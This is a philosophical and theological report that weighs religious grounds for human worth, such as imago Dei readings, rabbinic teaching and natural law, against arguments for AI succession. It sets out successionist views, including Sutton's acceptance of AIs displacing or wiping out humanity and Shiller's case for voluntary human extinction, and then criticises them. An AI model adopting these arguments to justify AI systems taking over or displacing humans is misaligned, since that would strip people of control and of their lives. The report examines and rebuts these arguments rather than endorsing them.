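# Religious grounds for the special worth of human nature against AI succession

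## What successionists claim and what a religious answer has to show

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the main bearers of intelligence and culture. It could happen by force, by drift or by consent. Successionists hold that this would be acceptable, or even good, if the successors were worthy. The idea predates today's AI systems. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* opens with a line from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, which pictures a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Many religious thinkers reply that human nature has a worth that a successor's greater abilities or happiness could not outweigh, and the Vatican has rejected replacement outright.

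The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says successionists are few but sit "in stations of great influence", in an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes successionism as gradually gaining momentum. In May 2026, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reported on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor".

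### The charge of speciesism

In July 2015, at Elon Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, Musk and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, argued about whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI companies, report that Page expected that humans would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist".

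Musk has a stake in this story. In April 2026, he told a jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because of Page's insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In an earlier telling, his offence was "being pro-human" (Fortune, 2023). Accounts differ in their details, and the biographer Walter Isaacson, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, places the quarrel at a party in 2013. But Musk is not the only source. Metz and colleagues spoke to two of the party's guests, and the Journal essay cites the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page argues that digital life is a "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. All of these accounts of Page's view are second-hand, so it is hard to say in what form he held it or whether he still does.

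Speciesism is a term from moral philosophy for giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Critics liken it to racism. The charge relies on the idea of moral status, which a being has if it can itself be wronged. Smashing a neighbour's laptop wrongs only the neighbour, but torturing the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog. Page's complaint has force only if it will be possible to wrong some future machines, as a dog or a person can be wronged.

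Metz and colleagues explain a "specieist" as a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. This is looser than the philosophers' definition, which applies only to someone who favours humans merely for their species. The stricter definition does not cover a person who can explain why being human matters, and the religious answer attempts that explanation.

### Sutton: succession as inevitable and welcome

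Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, has defended succession at length. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole or can arrange how the world should run. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

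Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only a forecast. Sutton's reasons for welcoming it are separate and looser. He counts the arrival of designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and thinks people should be proud of bringing it about. He says people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers, and he warns against the "entitlement" of supposing that things should always go well for humans because they came first. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) objects that thinkers of this kind conflate evolution with progress and goodness. Seeing AIs as offspring doesn't by itself justify succession either. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such beings could give human lives more meaning, but that is no reason for humans to give way to them. Patel, who accepted all four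 steps, pointed out that kinship is poor reassurance, since Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them.

It is not entirely clear how far Sutton would go. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. But when the author of the Journal essay asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping humanity out, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that if humans were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". His general position has not changed. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* records that in 2023 he was already arguing that granting autonomy to advanced AI might be desirable and even necessary. In *The future of AI*, a lecture of February 2026, Sutton again presented AI as an inevitable step in the universe's development, to be embraced "with courage, pride, and a sense of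 adventure".

A theologian could agree with him about the DNA. In the traditions discussed here, human nature means whatever makes a being human, which they understand as a unity of body and rational soul. The genome is at most a part of that unity. Dignity in this report means the worth that every human being has simply by being human, which Catholic texts call ontological dignity. It does not depend on talent or health, and a person cannot lose it by behaving badly.

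### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful case for succession comes from a philosopher. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction in favour of artificial creatures with better lives. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish. Shiller's list of such ways includes consciousness, emotion, free will (in whatever sense humans have it) and religious insight.
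2. It will be comparatively easy to leave human failings out. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival and not for well-being, so people age, crave what they cannot have and treat one another cruelly. A designer need not copy any of this.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
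4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that sustain human lives would do more good sustaining artificial ones.
5. The change need not cost living humans much.
6. So once such creatures are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction and pass its resources to them.

The third step is the main moral premise, and Shiller defends it by comparing it with the duty not to make the future worse. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain now. Yet the people who grow up on the hotter planet may exist only because of the policy that heated it, since large policies change who meets whom and which children they have. Those people cannot complain that the policy left them worse off. If wrecking the climate is still wrong, the reason must be that it lowers the overall level of well-being. It is then hard to see why people would have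 a duty not to lower that level but no reason to raise it. Shiller also argues that most policies with long-term effects do some harm and some good, so nearly all of them would be forbidden if the good could not count.

He hedges the conclusion more than its wording suggests. It does not justify force or suicide. Humans would die out through generational replacement, or through a "gradual petering out" in which each generation is much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He does not claim that anyone has a duty to go along with this, or that anyone may stop a couple from having natural children. He claims that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

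Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human life its depth. He replies that designers could build in the right amount of imperfection, and that it would be odd if humans already happened to have exactly that amount. The second is that medicine should perfect humans instead. He replies that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies nobody designed for repair, and that humans would still need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He partly concedes this, allowing that a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities.

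He also says that readers may take the whole argument as a *reductio*, a demonstration that one of its assumptions must be false, and he identifies the assumptions a sceptic might reject. A sceptic can deny that artificial minds are possible or that anyone could know they existed, hold that the living owe little to future generations, or maintain that human value is not replaceable. Religious writers sometimes make the first objection, but Shiller seems right to warn that it doesn't address the moral question and that a better understanding of minds could rule it out. The distinctively religious reply is that human value is irreplaceable. Shiller says he cannot easily see what that value might be.

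His later work bears mostly on the first step. In *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, Shiller (2022) warns that society may wrongly take digital minds to be conscious, and so end up with a future whose most advanced minds feel nothing. He has since worked on digital minds at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and notes in an online comment that proving an AI conscious would not settle how much it counts morally. These are reasons for delay and for care about the facts, but in giving them Shiller does not withdraw the moral argument.

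### Three kinds of succession

"Replacement" covers at least three events. In the first, the successors or their makers kill the existing humans. In the second, humans agree to let their numbers dwindle, as Shiller proposes. In the third, humans survive in whatever numbers they like but lose their central place to artificial minds, which do the thinking, hold the power and make the culture. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes gradual, non-violent obsolescence as more likely than destruction.

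A ban on killing the innocent rules out replacing humans by killing them, without any theory of what makes human nature special. It doesn't rule out letting the human population dwindle, because nobody dies early and the humans who would otherwise have been born never exist to be wronged. A ban on coercion helps if a government forces people to have fewer children, but the humans in Shiller's scenario choose freely.

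The usual theories of what makes one population better than another do not rule out succession either. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) assumes that sacrificing all of humanity to a happier being would be wrong, and asks whether it would be better to replace humans with such beings. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten artificial minds, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. Each swap would multiply the well-being those resources yield by a thousand, and would also raise the average. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, would count a smaller gain, but still a gain. A common version of their view adds up the square roots of each individual's well-being, so the ten minds would count for 10 × √100, or a hundred times as much as the human. On each of these views, every swap is an improvement, including the one that replaces the last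 human. Hong finds one existing theory that avoids this conclusion, a strict view on which a world can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for some particular person. That view implies that replacement is not better, but not that it is worse, so Hong builds a new theory to get that result.

Displacement is even harder to forbid, because everyone may still live and have children. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that even if nobody's rights are violated, digital minds that gain more from each unit of resources could have stronger moral claims than humans to state aid and natural resources. Weighing everyone's interests fairly would then put humans at a disadvantage. A religious writer who objects to this has to show that something is wrong with a world where humans are safe and fed but marginal.

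### Four tests for a religious ground

Religious writers offer several grounds for the special worth of human nature, and these grounds work in different ways. To compare them, this report applies the same four tests to each. The tests are original to this report.

To pass the test of coverage, the ground must apply to every human being, including newborn infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. A ground that rests on a person's present ability to reason fails. To pass the test of exclusion, the ground must leave out artificial minds. It need not deny them all moral status, since we can owe a being decent treatment without owing it control of the planet. But if the ground applies equally to machines and humans, it gives no reason to prefer humans. To pass the test of reason, the ground must explain why what it picks out matters. "Because they are ours" expresses a preference,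 and a successionist can reply that racists have defended their preferences in the same way.

Exclusion and reason pull against each other. To give a reason is usually to name a property and say what is valuable about it: humans think, love, choose freely, seek God. But if thinking is valuable, it is valuable wherever it occurs, and a machine that thinks has the same claim. Shiller's first assumption makes the difficulty as sharp as it can be, because it grants the machine any morally relevant property one cares to name. The obvious remedy is to name a property that machines cannot have. Shiller tries one himself, naturalness, in the sense of being the product of undirected natural forces. No artificial creature can be natural in that sense, so the exclusion is perfect. But he dismisses it as *ad hoc*, because nobody has explained why being undesigned should be a chief virtue. (It would be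 a strange choice for a believer in a creator in any case.)

A religious writer has two better options. The first is to name a property that is plainly valuable and argue, on independent grounds, that no machine could have it. The standard candidate is a rational soul that only God can create, so the argument depends on whether such souls exist and whether God might give one to a machine. The second is to appeal to a relationship. Parents have a real reason to save their own child first, though the child has no quality that other children lack. If God stands in a relation like this to human beings, it might single them out without their having any superior talent. This argument works only if God does not have the same relation with machines, and it raises Plato's question of whether God favours a thing because it is good or it is good because God favours it.

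The test of strength is whether the ground is weighty enough to forbid replacement, and many good reasons are not. Attachment to one's own kind might justify preferring humans to equally happy machines, but not to machines that would be a thousand times better off. The value of a species might require only that some members survive, which Shiller's small communities would satisfy. Dignity, as ordinarily understood, governs how to treat human beings who exist and does not obviously require that there be more of them. To rule out a voluntary and contented extinction, a religious answer has to show either that the continued existence of human beings is a good that no amount of extra happiness can outweigh, or that humanity has no right to end its own existence.

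## The image of God: four readings and whether a machine could bear it

The best-known religious ground for the special worth of human beings is the teaching that God made them in his image, in Latin *imago Dei*. The phrase occurs in only a few biblical verses, none of which defines it. Jews and Christians have long argued about its meaning, and some of their readings would allow a machine to bear God's image.

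In Genesis 1:26, on the sixth day of creation, God decides to make mankind "in our image, in our likeness, so that they may rule" over the animals. In the next two verses he creates them male and female, and tells them to be fruitful, fill the earth and subdue it. In Genesis 5:3 Adam has a son, Seth, in his own likeness and image, so the likeness passes to a newborn who has done nothing to earn it. In Genesis 9:6, after the Flood, God makes the image the basis of a law that whoever sheds human blood must have his own blood shed. By then people have disobeyed in Eden and filled the earth with violence, so the image evidently survives bad behaviour.

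In *A Philosopher Looks at Human Beings*, Ruse quotes Psalm 8 alongside Genesis as a statement of humanity's high status, though the psalm doesn't contain the word "image". The psalmist concedes that humans look small beside the moon and the stars, and asks why God should care about them at all. He answers that God made them "a little lower than the angels" and put everything under their feet. In the psalm, humans have their standing because God gave it to them, so a more impressive rival would not obviously take it away.

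The Hebrew word for image, *tzelem*, is concrete. Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist who also writes theology, notes in *Creating in Our Own Image* (2002) that translators render it elsewhere in the Old Testament as "duplicate", "idol" and even "painting". In the ancient Near East a statue could stand in for an absent ruler, and people thought of the king as the image of a god. A statue of a local ruler found in Syria in 1979 has an inscription that calls it by the Aramaic relatives of both Genesis words, "image" and "likeness". The International Theological Commission, a panel of theologians that advises the Vatican, points out in *Communion and Stewardship* (2004) that Genesis was new in giving every human being a title that neighbouring peoples kept for kings.

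Whether a machine could also bear the image of God depends on what bearing it involves. Two cases help to distinguish the readings: a woman with a profound cognitive disability who never acquires language, and an artificial agent that reasons better than any human. To pass the four tests, a reading must at least include the woman and exclude the agent.

### A power of the mind

For most of Christian history, theologians located the image in the mind. In the early fifth century, Augustine found it in memory, intelligence and will, which he thought together mirrored the Trinity. In the thirteenth, Thomas Aquinas placed it chiefly in the intellect's contemplation of God. Both men thought these powers had a purpose. In the International Theological Commission's summary of Augustine, the image orients a person to God "in invocation, knowledge and love". This reading easily passes the test of reason,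 because if God exists and is the greatest good, the ability to know and love him is plainly worth having.

The Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides gave a more uncompromising version in the first chapter of his *Guide of the Perplexed*, from about 1190. He was arguing against readers who inferred from Genesis that God has a human-shaped body. He replied that Hebrew has a different word for outward shape, and that *tzelem* means the form that makes a thing what it is, which in human beings is intellectual apprehension. A few chapters later he concluded that anyone who lacks this form is an animal in human shape. He took the verse about Seth to mean that Seth acquired the form through teaching, which Adam's earlier children never did.

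On this account, the woman without language does not bear the image. The artificial agent might, if what it does counts as apprehension, and it might bear the image more fully than most people do. Aquinas can include the woman because he distinguished three stages of the image, in nature, grace and glory, and held that the first is an aptitude for knowing and loving God that belongs to the human mind as such. She has this aptitude even though her disability keeps her from using it. His reasoning relies on the kind-based argument that a being has full moral status because of the kind of thing it is, rather than how it performs.

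Excluding the agent is harder. Aquinas would have denied that a machine has an intellect, but he would have needed grounds other than how well it reasons, since good reasoning is the usual evidence of an intellect. He could not have excluded the agent for being too intelligent, because he thought that angels bear the image more perfectly than humans do.

The reading is also too weak to forbid replacement. Intelligence comes in degrees, and a theologian who rests human worth on it has accepted a scale on which Sutton's successors rank above humans. One could reply that the capacity for God is a threshold and that everyone above it counts equally. But if the agent is above it too, equality gives no reason to keep humans in control of the world.

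Few theologians now hold the faculty reading in its simple form. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, traces its decline to Darwin, since researchers have found most of the supposedly unique human abilities, at least in part, in other animals. Advances in AI then challenged it further. Marius Dorobantu, who teaches theology and AI at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had played the board game Go for most of his life and describes the news of AlphaGo's 2016 victory over one of its greatest players as "shattering". Go masters explain their moves by saying that they felt good or looked beautiful, and he had thought computers were decades away from playing that way.

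### An office

Twentieth-century Old Testament scholars identified the image with the role God has given humans rather than with something humans have. Johannes Hehn proposed in 1915 that "image of God" is a royal title, and Gerhard von Rad developed the idea in his commentary on Genesis. Von Rad preferred the translation "as the image of God", which makes the whole person the image. He thought humans are placed on earth to represent God and uphold his claim to it, much as kings put up statues of themselves in provinces where they did not appear in person.

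If this reading describes a job, the woman does not bear the image, because she cannot govern anything. Herzfeld raises a similar objection, citing a 93-year-old friend who can do very little and is still, Herzfeld insists, in the image of God. But von Rad's comparison suggests a reply. A statue does nothing, yet it represents the king because he put it there. If the office works like that, the woman represents God as fully as anyone.

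The agent raises the same question of whether holding the office depends on doing the job or on being appointed to it. Dorobantu asks whether robots that ruled the world better than humans would be better images of God, and he observes that humans have set a low standard, given industrial farming and global warming. He can easily imagine people voluntarily handing most of their power to machines because the machines are competent and convenient.

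Some theologians think such machines could bear the image of God. Dorobantu (2022) reports in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* that Anne Foerst, who worked with the builders of the humanoid robot Cog at MIT, treats the image as a vocation that any sufficiently intelligent creature could take up. She is ready to drop the idea that the image makes humans different in kind from animals or machines, and she hopes that people who accept this will treat the rest of nature more responsibly. Karen O'Donnell also argues that advanced AI might have a legitimate claim to the image.

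If the office depends on appointment, the agent cannot hold it, however able it is, because God appointed human beings. But this reading then has trouble with the test of reason. A critic will ask why God chose them, and "because he did" sounds like the bare preference that Page accused Musk of having. Any better answer has to come from an account of God's love.

The office reading is strongest against a succession in which humans live on but no longer run anything. The International Theological Commission describes humans as stewards who share in God's rule and must "render an account" of how they used it. A steward may hire help but may not give the estate away, because it isn't his. The objection therefore applies to AI rule even if everyone consents to it. It has a gap, though, because a steward answers for results. If the animals and the climate would do better under an AI's management,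 a conscientious steward might be obliged to employ it. But he could not employ it on terms that left him unable to understand, correct or dismiss it, because he would then be answering for decisions that were no longer his.

Dorobantu tries to defend the office by giving it a higher purpose. He takes from the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae the idea that humans have a priestly vocation to raise the material world towards union with God. This sounds a little like successionism, since the futurists Ray Kurzweil and James Lovelock, whom Dorobantu (2021) criticises in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, also give humanity a cosmic task, which is to help bring about beings that will fill the universe with intelligence. In Lovelock's version, the machines think ten thousand times faster than people and keep them as something like pets, in a "peaceful retirement".

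Dorobantu answers that information is not the same as spirit, and that converting matter into computation is empty unless it serves the love between God and his creatures. He adds that the process would otherwise end in the heat death of the universe. This point is weak, since on the physics alone a universe run by humans has the same prospects. His point about love is better, but it makes the priestly office depend on a relationship. If a priest's work is to love God on the world's behalf, whether an agent could do that work depends on whether it could love.

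### A relationship

The Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth understood the image of God as a relationship. He read the plural in Genesis 1's "Let us make" as a sign of an exchange within the Trinity, between an "I" that calls and a "Thou" that answers, and saw a human counterpart in the pairing of man and woman ("male and female he created them"). In his view the image exists between persons, first between humans and God and then among humans, and not in anything a person is or does.

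Herzfeld adopts this view and applies it to AI: "If our center is in our relationships, then we need not fear replacement." She argues that fears of replacement come from defining people by the tasks they complete, since machines can complete tasks too. She also sets out Barth's four conditions for a real encounter. The two parties must look each other in the eye, which means letting themselves be known. They must speak and listen, help each other, and do so gladly. In *The Artifice of Intelligence*, Herzfeld later used the same conditions to ask whether people can have authentic relationships with an AI, and concluded that AI systems are tools.

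The condition about speech seems to exclude the woman without language. Barth insisted that human encounter "must become the event of speech". Herzfeld softens this by allowing that the speech need not be verbal, so long as one person addresses another and the other understands. Many people without language meet this looser condition when they greet, refuse or comfort others, but a person in a permanent coma does not. To include everyone, the relational reading has to rely on the relationship with God, which God can maintain alone.

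The International Theological Commission deals with the problem by treating relatedness as part of the permanent structure of a human being, so a person has it even when not relating to anyone. This continues a quarrel from the Reformation, when Catholics accused the Reformers of reducing the image to a pure relation and the Reformers accused Catholics of having a static idea of human nature.

On the relational reading, the agent's superior reasoning no longer counts in its favour, which is much of the reading's attraction. But that doesn't show that the agent cannot relate. Herzfeld treated conversation as a necessary condition, and in 2002 she wrote that no computer had come close to passing Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for human in a typed exchange. Machines now converse fluently, so the argument depends more on whether they have an inner life. Dorobantu discusses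 the theologians Jordan Wales, who argues that a person must have consciousness and an interior life, and Ted Peters, who says of the machines that "nobody is at home". Dorobantu agrees that current programs seem to lack an interior life, but he warns that it is unwise to declare that machines will never have one, because nobody can explain why humans do.

Dorobantu's own argument is about vulnerability. He writes that people seek one another out because they are needy and mortal, and that every deep relationship carries a risk of being hurt. A machine with copies of itself on several computers runs no such risk, and a being that made all its decisions by cold calculation would not do anything as irrational as falling in love. Dorobantu's *Cognitive Vulnerability, Artificial Intelligence, and the Image of God in Humans* (2021) extends the argument to cognitive biases, which he regards as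 part of what makes human intelligence relational. He thinks even a conscious machine might not be a person, because its senses, needs and experience of time would be so alien.

The description "cold calculator" fits a chess program better than a language model, which is trained on human writing, readily produces text about feelings and gives unreliable accounts of its own workings. An engineer could also make a machine vulnerable. John Puddefoot, whom Dorobantu quotes, thought a robot with humanlike intelligence would have to grow, feel pain and be "condemned one day to die". Those requirements could be read as obstacles, but an engineer could also use them as a specification. Shiller answered the objection about imperfection in the same way.

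Suppose the agent still stays outside. Relationships plainly matter, so the reading gives a reason to value humans, but what it forbids is less clear. Herzfeld is right that a machine cannot take over a woman's friendships the way it takes over her job. That makes her irreplaceable to the people who love her, but it does not follow that there must always be people. Shiller's final generation would have artificial progeny for company. On Barth's view, the last human being would still be deprived, with no other human to meet, but this deprivation would fall on a few people for one lifetime.

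### Whether the turn to relationship is a retreat

A sceptic may object that theologians identified the image with reason until machines could reason, and then moved it to something machines could not yet do. Some of the evidence supports the charge. In 2002 Herzfeld illustrated the failure of early AI with things that a two-year-old can do and computers could not, such as recognising a face or understanding a simple story. Theological Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* includes identifying faces and summarising texts among the supposedly human abilities that programmers have since given to machines. In *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike*, Dorobantu openly looks at "where AI currently struggles" and finds there "strong clues" that relationship is the key to human distinctiveness. The reliance on current failures should worry him, because theologians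 who draw the boundary there will have to redraw it whenever the technology improves.

The dates, however, do not fit the charge in its simplest form. Hehn published in 1915 and Barth worked out his account of the image in the 1940s, both arguing from the biblical text before AI existed as a field. A theologian who turns to relationship or vocation today is choosing a reading that already had independent support.

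Dorobantu also replies more generally that theology improves when something forces it to think again. He likes the theologian Aubrey Moore's remark that Darwinism, "under the guise of a foe, did the work of a friend". He says that after Darwin, theologians produced so many attractive readings of the image, each with biblical arguments for it, that theology alone cannot choose among them. Comparison with animals doesn't help much either, because humans outdo animals on nearly every count. A machine that reasons better than people but lacks their other advantages over animals is a sharper comparison, and it suggests that reason was the wrong candidate for the image.

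This is a fair defence of giving up on reason as the answer, but a weaker defence of relationship, since the same test could rule that out too. If machines turned out to have inner lives and to love people, Dorobantu would have to say either that they bear the image or that relationship was not the answer. He seems to regard the matter as open. His book on AI and the image of God, in press in 2026, is subtitled *Are We More than Intelligent Machines?* He also observes that the other side changes what it counts as AI. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore".

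Other recent writers want to avoid comparing the abilities of humans and machines. Istinatun and Metekohy (2026), responding to generative AI that mimics social as well as intellectual performance, look for an account of the image that does not reduce dignity to measurable capacities or simulated interactions. Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, proposes a "holistic account". In 2004 the International Theological Commission had similarly held that the whole human being, including the body, is in the image, and refused to single out intellect, upright posture or dominion over the earth. This view easily includes the woman, and no single new machine ability can threaten it. But it explains less, because "everything about being human" is hard to distinguish from "being human", and so it leaves the charge of speciesism unanswered.

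### A likeness to Christ

A holistic reading explains more if it specifies what the whole human being is supposed to resemble. For New Testament writers, the model is Christ. They call him the image of God, as Paul does in 2 Corinthians 4:4, and describe other people as growing into his likeness. In the second century Irenaeus distinguished the "image", which human beings have through what they are, from the "likeness", which they acquire through moral transformation. The International Theological Commission describes the image as in a real sense "still in the process of becoming". Each person passes from creation through conversion to salvation, and God will complete the likeness at the resurrection.

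The Commission adds that becoming the image takes "active participation", which seems to exclude the woman. But the process starts with her creation and ends with a resurrection that God brings about, so on this reading her disability does not determine what she will become. The agent is further from this model than from any of the others, because the model is a particular human life, lived in a body. The philosopher Rajesh Sampath has imagined an intelligent robot that interprets Christ as a divine program, and his death and resurrection as the program switching itself off and on. Dorobantu finds this perhaps correct in the letter but not in the spirit. Excluding the agent more firmly would require an account of why God became human and not something else, which is a question for the doctrine of the incarnation.

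This reading also changes what counts as excellence. Insights' *The Imago Dei in the Age of AI*, an article from the Uniting Church in Australia, points to Jesus, who touched lepers, wept at funerals and washed his friends' feet. By that standard, the agent gains nothing by reasoning better than everyone else, though a gentle and self-sacrificing machine might do well.

The Christ-centred reading offers a direct reply to Shiller's proposal to build better beings. The International Theological Commission was discussing genetic engineering when it called the production of a superhuman with new spiritual faculties "unthinkable", because the spiritual principle of a human being is not a human product. It held that people truly improve only by uniting themselves to Christ. If God intends to perfect human beings, anyone who replaces them with better beings has misunderstood where the improvement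 will come from. Even so, this reading does not imply that humans must keep up their numbers, because God could raise the dead even if the species had long been extinct.

The Commission also quotes John Paul II's statement that nobody may treat a human being as "a pure means or instrument either to the species or to society". Sutton's remark about humans holding the universe back conflicts with this principle, which forbids sacrificing people to any such project. But the principle would also forbid forcing people to have children to keep humanity going.

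### One stamp, many coins

Rabbinic writers came closer to an argument against dying out. In the Mishnah, the code of Jewish law from about 200 CE, judges must warn witnesses in a capital trial that God created Adam alone to teach that whoever destroys one life has, as it were, destroyed a whole world (Sanhedrin 4:5). The warning adds that a person who strikes many coins with one stamp makes them all alike, but God stamps every person with the seal of Adam and no two are the same. The passage doesn't use the word *tzelem*, but Roman coins carried the emperor's portrait, so the comparison clearly alludes to the image of God.

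The woman without language has the stamp by descent, as Seth did, and the agent does not. The judges mention the common ancestor to stop anyone from claiming that his father was greater than his neighbour's, not to make descent the reason for valuing her, which would be a poor reason on its own. Her life has weight because she is one of a kind and worth a world, so nothing else could make up for her loss. This is a candidate for the irreplaceable human value that Shiller said he could not easily identify. It does not by itself exclude every machine. If its makers can copy an agent exactly, it resembles the coins, but an agent they could not copy might also be unique.

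The judges also remind the witnesses that Cain was answerable for the blood of Abel and of all the descendants Abel would have had. People who never existed therefore count as part of the loss, but only when someone has been killed. A discussion in the Babylonian Talmud (Yevamot 63b) goes further. The rabbis notice that the verse forbidding murder, which gives the image of God as its reason, comes directly before a command to be fruitful and multiply. One concludes that a man who does not try to have children is like someone who sheds blood, another that he diminishes the divine image, and Ben Azzai that he does both.

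This is an objection to Shiller's "gradual petering out", provided that machines do not also bear the image. If each human being makes God present in the world in some way, a dwindling humanity means less of that presence, even if nobody dies early and everyone is content. The objection does not imply a duty to have as many children as possible, since the school of Hillel held that a son and a daughter were enough. Ben Azzai never married. When his colleagues complained that he preached well but did not practise, he said that his soul was in love with the Torah and that others could keep the world going. His excuse depends on other people having children, so it fails if everyone uses it.

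## Natural law and the worth of a rational nature

The natural law tradition, which comes chiefly from Thomas Aquinas, derives moral reasons from the goods proper to human nature. Its defenders think that anyone who reflects on human life can recognise those goods, believer or not. It does not start from scripture, unlike the rabbis' objections to childlessness, which were based on interpreting verses of Genesis.

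The natural law tradition supplies two arguments against AI succession. The kind-based argument is that every human being has full moral worth because of the kind of thing a human being is. The argument from human goods is that people have reason to carry on human life because its goods are theirs to pursue. The distinction matters because the kind-based argument excludes machines from this worth only by relying on a disputed theory of the mind, which the argument from human goods may not need.

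### Persons, souls and natural inclinations

Early in the sixth century, the Roman philosopher Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. A substance here is a thing that exists in its own right, such as a horse, rather than a feature or part of such a thing. So a hand is not a person, and neither is humanity in general, which many people share. The definition doesn't mention human beings, and Boethius, who was writing about Christ, counted God and the angels as persons too.

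Aquinas combined this definition with Aristotle's account of living things. On that account, a soul is the form that makes a living thing's matter into an oak or a dog, not a ghost lodged in a body. A human being has one rational soul, which accounts for her digestion as well as her thinking. The philosopher Edward Feser, a present-day follower of Aquinas, collects the relevant passages in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013). Aquinas held that understanding is not the work of any bodily organ, but that in this life people cannot understand anything without images from the senses and imagination, which are bodily. He noticed that an injury to the organ of imagination can stop a man from understanding things he already knows. On this view, the injury blocks the use of the intellect without removing it, and the same would be true of the woman without language from the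 discussion of God's image.

In his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas bases natural law on the precept that people should pursue good and avoid evil, and he works out what is good for them from three levels of inclination. Like every substance, human beings tend to preserve their own being, so whatever protects human life belongs to the natural law. Like other animals, they mate and bring up their young. As rational beings, they are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society. A person has grounds to act on an inclination only when reason recognises its object as a good.

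### The kind-based argument in steps

The fullest modern statement of the kind-based argument is by the philosopher Patrick Lee and the legal scholar Robert George. Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, an essay for the US President's Council on Bioethics, were mainly concerned with abortion and euthanasia. Their argument runs:

1. People have to use and destroy some living things, such as wheat and harmful bacteria, and it is wrong to treat other beings that way. So there is a line between the two, and it needs a basis that is not arbitrary.
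2. The basis must be either an attribute that a being can have more or less of, or the kind of substance the being is.
3. Mental abilities come in degrees. If moral worth depended on them, it would come in degrees too, and human beings would not be equals.
4. So full worth must depend on the kind of substance a being is, which does not come in degrees.
5. The kind that matters is one with a rational nature, meaning a natural capacity for conceptual thought and free choice.
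6. Every human being has a rational nature for as long as she lives, whether or not she can use it at the moment.
7. So every human being has full and equal worth.

The third step is the most damaging to successionism. Lee and George say that if interests alone counted, a rat with a slightly worse toothache than a child's would have the better claim to treatment. They also quote the philosopher Richard Arneson, who noticed that if richer interests raise a human above a baboon, they also raise a creative genius above "an ordinary average Joe". A successionist who ranks artificial minds above human ones extends the same scale upwards, so anyone who refuses to rank an average person below a genius has a reason to distrust that scale.

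Lee and George appeal to fairness for the fifth step. A woman who goes about her life asks other people to respect what she is doing, which is an appeal to their reason. She can make that demand only of rational beings, and having made it, she would be inconsistent if she did not respect their lives in return.

They add that if people mattered only as containers for something valuable, the basic moral rule would be to maximise the contents, and it would not be wrong to kill a child if that made it possible to have two. Shiller, who rules out force, can agree that such a killing would be monstrous. But his case for replacement aims at more well-being in the future, whoever enjoys it, which looks much like valuing the contents over the container.

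### The argument from marginal cases

Most critics attack the sixth step. Philosophers use the term "marginal cases" for human beings whose mental abilities are far below the usual range. The argument from marginal cases starts from the question of what trait could raise all humans above all animals. Some humans lack demanding traits such as language or moral choice, and many animals share the traits that nearly every human has, such as the ability to feel pain. So it seems that, to be consistent, people must either treat some animals much better or accept that some humans have a lower status than others.

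Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, accepts the lower status. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) he proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals.

Lee and George reply that Singer should look for an underlying capacity, not a present ability. Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject*, explains the difference with an eighteen-year-old student who says she can run a marathon, meaning that she could after eight or ten weeks' training. An infant can reason in a similar sense, because her nature is already developing towards it. Lee calls this a radical capacity. He argues that it differs from a usable capacity only in degree, and that such a difference cannot justify killing one being and protecting the other.

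Lee also imagines falling into a coma from a disease that will destroy all his memories and skills. He will wake up, but will have to learn to walk and talk again. Killing him during the coma would obviously be wrong, and Lee thinks this is because he is still a being of a rational kind, with a rational future. His past mental life cannot be the reason, since none of it will come back.

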